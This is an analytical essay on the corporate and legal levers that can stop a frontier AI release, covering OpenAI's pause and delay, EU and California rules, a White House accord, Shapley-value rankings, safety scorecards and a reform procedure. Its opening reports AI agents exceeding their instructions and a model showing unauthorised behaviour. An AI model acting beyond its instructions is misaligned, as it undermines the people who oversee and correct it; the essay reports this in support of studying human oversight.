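OpenAI stopped twice more in September. It paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Then, on 28 September, it delayed releasing a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

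These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic view of the existing levers. Staff found a problem and reported it, and someone with authority called a halt. If NPR's account is right, researchers with no known right to stop a release helped delay one in September. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some real authority without formal authority.

It is not known who decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR attributes the delay to the company, as does CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If OpenAI followed the procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*, leadership made the decision. The Safety and Security Committee might have insisted on the delay, agreed to it, or heard about it afterwards.

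The August pause also seems to have left management less choice than the September delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Once OpenAI accepted that a model might be Critical, its framework called for safeguards during development, and leadership could have ignored that rule only by breaking a published commitment. According to NPR, Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Jain spoke of a "bar", but the reports don't connect it to a published threshold, so a management unwilling to delay the model could have set the bar a little lower.

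Management also had unusually good reasons to accept the delay. The July break-in at Hugging Face was still recent. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and executives were due at the White House the day after the delay became public. The company had begun releasing the earlier GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it was holding back an improvement to an existing product. That is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back the only product that could keep up with a rival.

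So these stops show that OpenAI's managers can stop when they want to, but they are much weaker evidence on whether anyone could have stopped managers who didn't want to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the formal power to do so, but to use it, the committee would have had to learn of the problem in time, disagree with executives who knew the model better, and count on engineers to obey. At Anthropic, the board could have imposed a pause by vote, and the Trust could have tried to change the board. At Google DeepMind, the answer depends on whether an executive can overrule the councils, which is unknown.

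The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra can't count as evidence that the committee's veto works. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to block it, but the announcement would have read the same if the committee had played no part.

OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference, without publishing anything dangerous, by stating for each delay who first proposed it, when the committee received the test results, and whether the committee asked for changes. A delay would be particularly informative if the company badly needed the model, a competitor was ahead, and the public was paying little attention, because it would suggest that the company had a reason other than good will.

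How a pause ends matters as much as how it begins. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to the company. Management that pauses voluntarily can also resume when waiting becomes expensive. If resuming required the committee's written approval, the pause would last until someone outside management was satisfied. This reform might be easier to win than a veto over every release, since it applies only when the company has already admitted that something is wrong.

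### What the laws and the accord require

Governments can require some of the combinations of levers that companies haven't chosen, or create their own way to stop a release. The main instruments differ greatly in how many levers they combine.

| Instrument | Levers it includes | Important levers it leaves out | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Board-level oversight, a separate risk executive, assurance, resources, protection from retaliation | A veto outside management; removal protection; a fixed budget | Companies choose whether to sign, but the law behind it binds them all |
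| California SB 53 | A published policy, whistleblower protection, an internal reporting channel | A veto, a protected budget, outside audit | Yes |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Certification by approved outside bodies | Changes inside the company | Certification would be voluntary |
| California AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors | A duty on developers to have an audit | It would bind auditors |
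| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | No veto or protected budget among its reported terms | No |

The EU's code comes closest to a bundle. A company that signs it commits to allocating responsibility for systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm, across its whole organisation. The code divides this responsibility into four parts: overseeing how the company handles these risks, owning and managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A company can show it has met this commitment by giving oversight to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.

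The same commitment also requires the company to give those responsible appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy attitude to risk, which includes letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against those who report concerns. The code therefore combines a reporting line with resources and protection, as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA to do.

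The word "appropriate" weakens the code because it lets a company decide for itself how much computing power its risk team needs, and nothing prevents the company from cutting that amount when a launch is late. The risk executive has no special protection from dismissal. The code also requires companies to proceed only if they themselves find the risks acceptable, but it doesn't give the board committee or anyone else outside management a right to refuse.

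The EU's AI Act also allows enforcement from outside the company. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission could use these powers against an unwilling management, whether or not the company signed the code of practice.

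However, the Commission will usually act late. It can withdraw a model from the European market only after its release, when customers already rely on it, and the model may remain available elsewhere. Like the boss who can only stop a project that is under way, the Commission will probably save this power for very serious cases. Its power to demand information may be more useful day to day, especially if a worried employee tells it what to ask for.

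California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share the concerns raised through it with their officers and directors at least every three months. This combines whistleblower protection with board oversight on a small scale, since directors hear about concerns that managers might not have mentioned. But the law gives directors no new right to act on those concerns, and a company could release a model before the next update reaches them.

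The California bills SB 813 and AB 1405 addressed different parts of outside auditing, but neither had become law by the end of 2025. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if a certified model injured someone. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out certain audits, and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

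The two proposals look like complements. If certification gives developers legal protection and they can choose their certifier, they have a reason to look for the most lenient one. A register with a complaints procedure would make leniency riskier for the auditor. The register alone would do little for frontier safety, because no frontier developer would have to hire anyone on it. SB 813 wouldn't have depended entirely on the other bill to check certifiers, because it would have let the attorney general withdraw approval from them.

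Neither bill would have changed who makes decisions inside a company. A developer could have obtained a certificate and then ignored its own safety team's warning about the next version. Critics of SB 813 could also argue that the legal defence might make things worse, because a developer with less to fear from lawsuits has less reason to keep looking for problems. That would be the overcompensation Sagan described.

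The White House accord has a better combination on paper but the least force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could support one another quite well, because the controls produce records, the auditor checks whether they are true, and the committee has the standing to act on the findings.

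The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its effect will therefore depend on details that each company settles for itself. If management chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and receives the report first, the committee may learn little. If the committee does these things instead, the accord could strengthen the companies' boards without any new law. A company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor might face legal action for deceiving the public, but a company could lawfully end the audits and say so.

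Securities law works similarly. Anthropic must describe its governance to investors, who can sue if the description is materially false. That makes its registration statement better evidence than a blog post. But the cover page states that the securities regulator has neither approved the shares nor passed judgement on the document's accuracy. The regulator also doesn't assess whether the Trust could stop a dangerous model. If the Trust lost its power over the board, Anthropic would have to tell its shareholders, but securities law wouldn't require it to restore that power.

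## What a ranking of safety levers can and cannot say

Reformers rarely get every safety lever they want, so they ask which one matters most. When levers depend on each other, the answer varies with which ones a company already has. An invented example illustrates this with three levers: a veto held outside management (A), information rights for the board (B) and a protected budget (C).

| Levers in place | Value | Adding A (veto) | Adding B (information rights) | Adding C (budget) |
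|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 0 | – | 6 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | – | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 2 | – |
| A and B | 6 | – | – | 6 |
| A and C | 5 | – | 7 | – |
| B and C | 3 | 9 | – | – |
| All three | 12 | – | – | – |

The veto alone is worth 0 here because its holder knows too little to refuse anything. Information rights alone are worth 2 because directors who learn of a danger can press managers to deal with it. A protected budget alone is worth 1 because managers fix some of the problems that testers find.

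A company with no levers should rank the veto last. A company with all three should rank it first, because losing the veto would subtract 9, losing information rights 7 and losing the budget 6. A company that has only information rights or only the budget should add the veto next. The veto adds 4 in either case, while the alternative adds 1 if the company has information rights and lacks the budget, and 2 if it has the budget and lacks information rights.

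Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which lever matters most, because one is thinking of a company with no safety structure and the other of a company that has nearly everything. An accident investigator who studies a company with well-informed directors and a good testing budget will find that it lost 9 for lack of a veto. She may then recommend a veto to every company, including those where it would add nothing.

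### Averaging over every order

One way to get a single ranking is to average what each lever adds over every order in which a company could adopt them (six orders for three levers). This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them.

| Order of adoption | Veto adds | Information rights add | Budget adds |
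|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, information rights, budget | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Veto, budget, information rights | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Information rights, veto, budget | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Information rights, budget, veto | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Budget, veto, information rights | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Budget, information rights, veto | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.33** | **4.33** | **3.33** |

For any number of levers n, the Shapley value of lever i is

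φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks lever i, and s is the number of levers in S. With three levers, this gives a weight of one third to a company that has nothing, one sixth to each company that has one of the other levers, and one third to a company that has both. For the veto, that comes to 0/3 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 9/3, or 4.33.

The three Shapley values add up to 12, the worth of the full set. A lever that never changes anything gets zero, and two levers that always contribute equally get the same value. If a company already had all three levers, these properties would make the Shapley value a fair way to divide the credit among them.

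The ranking is a poor guide to what a company should do next. In the example, the veto and information rights tie at 4.33. Only two kinds of company face a choice between them, those with no levers and those with only a budget. A company with no levers should choose information rights, which add 2 more than the veto, but one with only a budget should choose the veto, which adds 2 more than information rights. These differences cancel in the average, so the tie is wrong for both.

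The formula also treats every order as equally likely, although companies adopt some levers much more readily than others, and it leaves out what each lever costs. The average might still be useful to someone who had to write one rule for many companies without knowing anything about them. But finding out which levers a company already has usually takes less work than estimating the eight values the calculation needs.

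### Scorecards that add up separate items

Most public ratings of AI developers give points for separate items and then add or average them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. They gave each criterion a score from 0% to 100% and a weight that reflects how important they think it is for managing risk. Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. (They rated the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the promise to pause.)

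In a weighted sum, an item earns the same points whatever else the company has. Every pair of items therefore scores zero on the four-number test, and the scorecard in effect leaves out any interaction between levers. Stelling and colleagues make some exceptions for substitutes. For example, strong outside verification of a company's security measures can make up for weak evidence from the company itself. They have no similar rule for levers that depend on each other.

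Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for board oversight because its policy leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. But the policy scored only 10% for reporting risks to management and the board, and 0% for internal audit. Judging by the policy, Naver's directors have the authority to make final decisions but no reliable way to learn about the risks involved.

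Naver got 18% for governance, more than Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) or xAI (16%). Half of those points came from its board committee. If Naver raised its risk reporting score to 75%, the highest any company achieved, its governance score would rise by only about 2 points. But if the committee currently hears almost nothing about risks, better reporting could improve safety more than anything else on the list.

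The ratings cover published documents rather than what companies do, so Naver's directors may hear much more than its policy promises. Stelling and colleagues also warn that the ratings measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company can earn points for outside audits even if it chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence.

The scorecard's estimate of possible improvement also depends on adding up items. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Such a company would combine a board committee like Naver's with a management risk committee like that of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and internal audit like Microsoft's. These practices might reinforce each other or might not fit together at all. Stelling and colleagues caution that what works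 at one company may not work at another.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in up to six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and could weigh the 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

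An expert who can choose her own weights can notice when one practice undoes another. The reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. They also found that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions, so the thresholds did not bind it in practice. A simple count of policies would have given Meta credit for the whistleblowing policy and xAI credit for the thresholds.

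But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much a reviewer deducted for a hollow reform or whether another reviewer deducted anything. Averaging the six areas also brings back some of the original problem. A company can make up for a release process that ignores test results by running better tests, because the two count under different areas.

### Scoring by the weakest item

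If a missing lever can make the others useless, a scorecard could give a company the score of its weakest item. All-or-none scoring is stricter and gives credit only to companies that have every item. Hospitals use this rule for some sets of treatments and count a patient as a success only if she received everything she needed. If a hospital provides each of five treatments to 90% of patients, and the omissions are independent, its average score is 90% but its all-or-none score is 59%.

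The table applies two rules to the three-lever example. The additive rule gives each lever its Shapley value in points. The all-or-none rule gives 12 points for the full set and zero for any smaller set.

| Levers in place | Actual value | Sum of points | All-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0 | 4.33 | 0 |
| Information rights | 2 | 4.33 | 0 |
| Budget | 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Veto and information rights | 6 | 8.67 | 0 |
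| Veto and budget | 5 | 7.67 | 0 |
| Information rights and budget | 3 | 7.67 | 0 |
| All three | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The sum overvalues every incomplete set, giving more than a third of the points to a company with only a hollow veto. It also scores information rights and a budget the same as a veto and a budget, although the second pair is worth considerably more. All-or-none scoring is right for the hollow veto but wrong for every other incomplete set. A company with a veto and information rights would score zero, although it already had half the full value.

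The choice of rule can change real rankings substantially. Stelling and colleagues divide governance into six parts, and G42 has the second-highest governance score, 38%, despite scoring zero for oversight by a board or similar body. If each company were scored by its weakest part, G42 would fall from second place to a six-way tie for last. SaferAI, the non-profit that produced the ratings, had helped write G42's policy.

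A six-way tie isn't very informative, and the Future of Life Institute's grades also produce one if each company is judged by its weakest area. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Meta, which got a D+ overall, would rank no higher than Mistral, which came last overall. Meta could also improve in five areas without raising its score, so the rating would give it little reason to try.

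Mistakes also matter more under these rules. If a rater misreads one of 65 items, the average hardly changes, but the misreading could decide a company's whole score if only the weakest item counts. A badly chosen item has a similar effect, because a company that sensibly ignores it will fail. Companies would therefore have good reason to lobby for a short list of easy items, and the scorecard would be useless if every company passed.

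A compromise is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. Suppose one company scores 90% for its veto, 90% for information rights and 10% for its budget, and another scores 50% for each. The first has the higher average, 63% against 50%. But if a rater takes the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, the first company gets 43% and the second still gets 50%. This method penalises a weak lever without ignoring the others. It also treats every lever as essential, so it would be unfair to a company that uses outside auditors to replace a missing internal audit unit.

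### What prosecutors ask

The US Department of Justice faces a similar problem when it investigates a company for a crime. Prosecutors want to know whether the company had an effective compliance programme, meaning its arrangements for preventing and detecting misconduct, because this affects the penalty and other terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask three questions:

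1. Is the programme well designed?
2. Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and power for it to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

These questions are better than most scorecards for finding a hollow reform. A company with a well-written policy and no staff to carry it out would do well on the first and badly on the other two. The department made the second question more specific in June 2020. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Quick Compliance Takeaways from DOJ's Recent Guidance Updates* (2020), the question had been about effective implementation and was now about resources and power.

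The more detailed questions are often about the links between practices. A company might get credit on a scorecard for having an anonymous reporting hotline. Prosecutors ask whether anyone has used it, whether employees know about it and feel comfortable using it, and whether compliance staff have full access to the reports. They also ask whether the company tests the hotline, for example by following one report from start to finish. Someone assessing an AI developer could similarly follow a safety warning to see whether it reaches the board unchanged.

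The guidance describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula", so prosecutors can adapt them to the company. But two prosecutors could disagree about the same programme, and nobody could use their answers to rank a hundred companies. The department does partly explain its judgements. In a speech in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, an official said that every corporate settlement describes the company's remedial work and how prosecutors evaluated it.

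Prosecutors also have advantages over people who rate AI developers. They can usually obtain internal documents, and they start with a known failure that they can trace through the company. A rater with only public documents can judge design fairly well, but will struggle to learn about resources and will often have to guess about practice. Outside assessors with access to staff and records, such as those OpenAI agreed to admit, could do better.

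Even with good access, it is hard to show that a safeguard works against something that has never happened. A developer that has not released a catastrophic model may have been careful or lucky. Near misses and staged tests can help, but they may not resemble a real catastrophe. The department's questions also help prosecutors find weaknesses, but not decide which to fix first. A prosecutor may conclude that a programme lacks both money and authority, and still not know whether more money or more authority would do more good.

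### Why reformers need some kind of ranking

Ranking levers is still useful because reformers usually have limited influence. An investor may get one meeting a year with a board, and a legislator may have the votes for one requirement but not five. If they don't say which lever they want, the company will probably choose for them, and managers are likely to prefer the one that restricts them least.

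A ranking can also take account of uncertainty about the company. In the example, the veto adds between 0 and 9, information rights between 2 and 7, and the budget between 1 and 6, depending on what is already in place. A reformer who knows nothing about the company and wants the largest guaranteed gain should ask for information rights, which add at least 2. This cautious rule will sometimes miss a company where the veto would have added 9, but it keeps her from using her only chance on a lever that adds nothing.

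One ranking may also suit many companies if they have the same gaps. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve policies a zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven a zero for internal audit. If companies lack in practice what their policies leave out, most start from a similar position on these two levers. Stelling and colleagues add that ratings can put reputational pressure on companies. When one company makes a commitment, the others find it harder to call it impractical.

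The most useful part of a scorecard may be its advice for each company, which can take account of what that company already has. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI, which already has an advisory group, stop its leadership from overriding the group. It advises Google DeepMind to make clear who can halt a release, and xAI to build a substantial safety team. These recommendations imply a separate ranking of safety levers for each company, and they seem more informative than the difference between a C+ and a C. However, nobody has tested whether companies that follow them become safer.

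### One bottleneck or everything at once

Development economists have had a similar argument about poor countries, which often received long lists of recommended reforms. In 2005, Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed that governments first look for the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would do most for growth. They called the method growth diagnostics.

An economist using the method first asks whether firms invest too little because they can't get affordable finance or because they have too few profitable projects. If finance is the problem, she asks whether the country saves too little or its banks work badly. If profits are the problem, she looks at things like roads, skills and the risk that the government will take the proceeds. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco argued that Brazil had good projects but expensive finance, while El Salvador had cheaper finance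 but too few good projects. A reform that made borrowing easier would therefore have helped Brazil much more.

Economists who use this approach look for clues such as high prices and people working hard to get around an obstacle. Similar clues could appear at an AI developer. If safety researchers keep borrowing computing power from friendly colleagues, the budget may be the constraint. If directors learn about missed approvals from an employee in private, as OpenAI's did in one of the incidents before Altman's dismissal, information is probably the constraint.

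Looking for a bottleneck works best when one weakness is much worse than the rest. In the five-step model, fixing the one weak step at an otherwise good company made a large difference, and engineers' importance measures point to the same step. But when all five steps were weak, fixing just one hardly helped. Such a company has no single bottleneck, and looking for one may waste time it could spend planning a broader reform.

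If a company reforms everything at once, nobody has to work out how the levers interact, and managers cannot respond to one reform by weakening another step. However, this approach needs far more political support and management attention, and if safety gets worse, nobody will know which change was responsible. It is most realistic when a company is new, is rebuilding after a crisis or needs a regulator's approval to restructure, as OpenAI did in 2025.

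If a company has to adopt reforms one at a time, the order affects how much protection it has in the meantime. Suppose the company in the three-lever example adopts one lever a year. Over three years, adopting information rights, then the veto, then the budget gives a total of 2 + 6 + 12, or 20. Adopting the budget, then information rights, then the veto gives 1 + 3 + 12, or 16. Both orders end with the same three levers, but the second gives less protection in the first two years.

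### When a partial reform makes things worse

These comparisons all assume that moving closer to a good design is an improvement. The theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956, gives a reason to doubt this. If something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the other conditions may leave it worse off.

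A textbook example is a monopoly that pollutes. Monopolies are inefficient because they produce too little in order to keep prices high. But a polluting monopoly also pollutes less as a result, so one fault partly makes up for the other. If the government breaks up the monopoly and does nothing about pollution, output and pollution will both rise, and the harm from the extra pollution could exceed the benefit of lower prices.

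An AI developer could have faults that offset each other too. Suppose its tests are poor and its approval process is slow and disorganised. The delays give outside researchers time to find dangers that the tests missed. Giving one committee clear responsibility and a firm deadline would speed up approvals. That would be a clear improvement if the tests were good, but it could let more dangerous models through while they remain poor.

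This is a problem for any scorecard that measures distance from an ideal list. A company that scores 40% may not be safer than one that scores 30%, even if every item on the list is a good idea. The theory removes the guarantee that partial reforms help, but it doesn't imply that they usually do harm, so reformers have to look at the particular company.

If safety levers are complements, one that does no harm alone will do no harm once the others are in place. A reformer who is confident that they are complements can therefore concentrate on whether the next lever might do damage before the rest are in place. With substitutes, she needs to check for harm after the others are in place, because a lever that helps alone may do harm then, as extra guards might.

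### Does demanding a full bundle excuse inaction?

A company that dislikes reform could use the case for bundles to avoid it. Its managers could agree that a veto is useless without information rights and a protected budget, say they can't provide all three this year, and do nothing. Reformers can also end up with nothing if they turn down every offer that seems incomplete.

The managers' conclusion doesn't follow from their argument. If a veto does little because its holder is poorly informed, the company has a good reason to inform her. In the example, a company with only a veto can gain 6 by adding information rights, three times as much as a company with no levers would gain by adding them. The studies of banks and workplaces only occasionally suggest that a lever is worthless alone. A reformer should usually accept an easy-to-adopt lever that the company offers, unless she has a specific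 reason to expect harm.

She can accept it without treating the matter as settled. To keep critics from losing interest after a hollow reform, she could state what the new lever still lacks and ask for a published timetable for supplying it. For example, a company might announce a veto in January and commit to giving its holder access to all test results by June. A rater could record the veto as adopted but give no credit for its effect until the holder has that access.

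The full bundle then serves as a plan, and people can approve of the first step before the company completes the rest. Some steps may need tighter conditions. For example, if a new committee would speed up approvals before the tests are good enough, the company could set up the committee immediately but keep the old timetable until the tests improve.

### Choosing the next lever

A reformer can choose a lever by estimating what each available one would add to the company as it is now. The following procedure needs only rough judgements.

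1. **List the levers that work.** A written policy isn't enough. The Justice Department's questions help here, because they ask whether each lever has resources and whether anyone uses it. Mistakes at this stage can be large. In the example, a veto adds 9 to a company with information rights and a protected budget, but if both exist only on paper, it adds nothing.

2. **Follow a real decision.** Take a recent release or near miss and trace how the company found the danger, reported it, decided what to do and carried out the decision. Where the warning stopped or lost its force is a good candidate for the bottleneck. The Justice Department expects something similar after misconduct. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a law firm's memo on the 2026 policy, notes that companies still have to analyse the root causes and address them.

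3. **Estimate what each available lever would add.** The estimate should include its cost, how managers are likely to respond and whether it could do harm before other levers arrive. Rough ranges are often enough. Suppose a company has information rights, and a veto would add somewhere between 2 and 6 while a budget would add about 1. The veto is the better choice throughout that range, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision.

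4. **If no single lever adds much, look at pairs.** A reformer who considers only one lever at a time may miss two that are worth a lot together. If the company will agree to only one of them now, she should try to get a date for the other.

5. **Consider what is likely to come next.** Suppose a company with no levers offers either a veto or a budget, and might add information rights later. The veto is worth nothing now and 6 with information rights, while the budget is worth 1 now and 3 with them. Judged by where the company ends up, the veto is the better choice if the chance of getting information rights is more than one in four. Accepting the veto may itself raise that chance, if its holder starts asking for information.

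6. **Check the result and choose again.** The reformer should say in advance what she expects to change. If nothing does, the lever may be waiting for another one, or she may have misjudged the bottleneck. If it works, the bottleneck has probably moved. A company that has just given its directors good information may find that they now see dangers clearly and have no power to stop a release, which would put the veto at the top of the next list.
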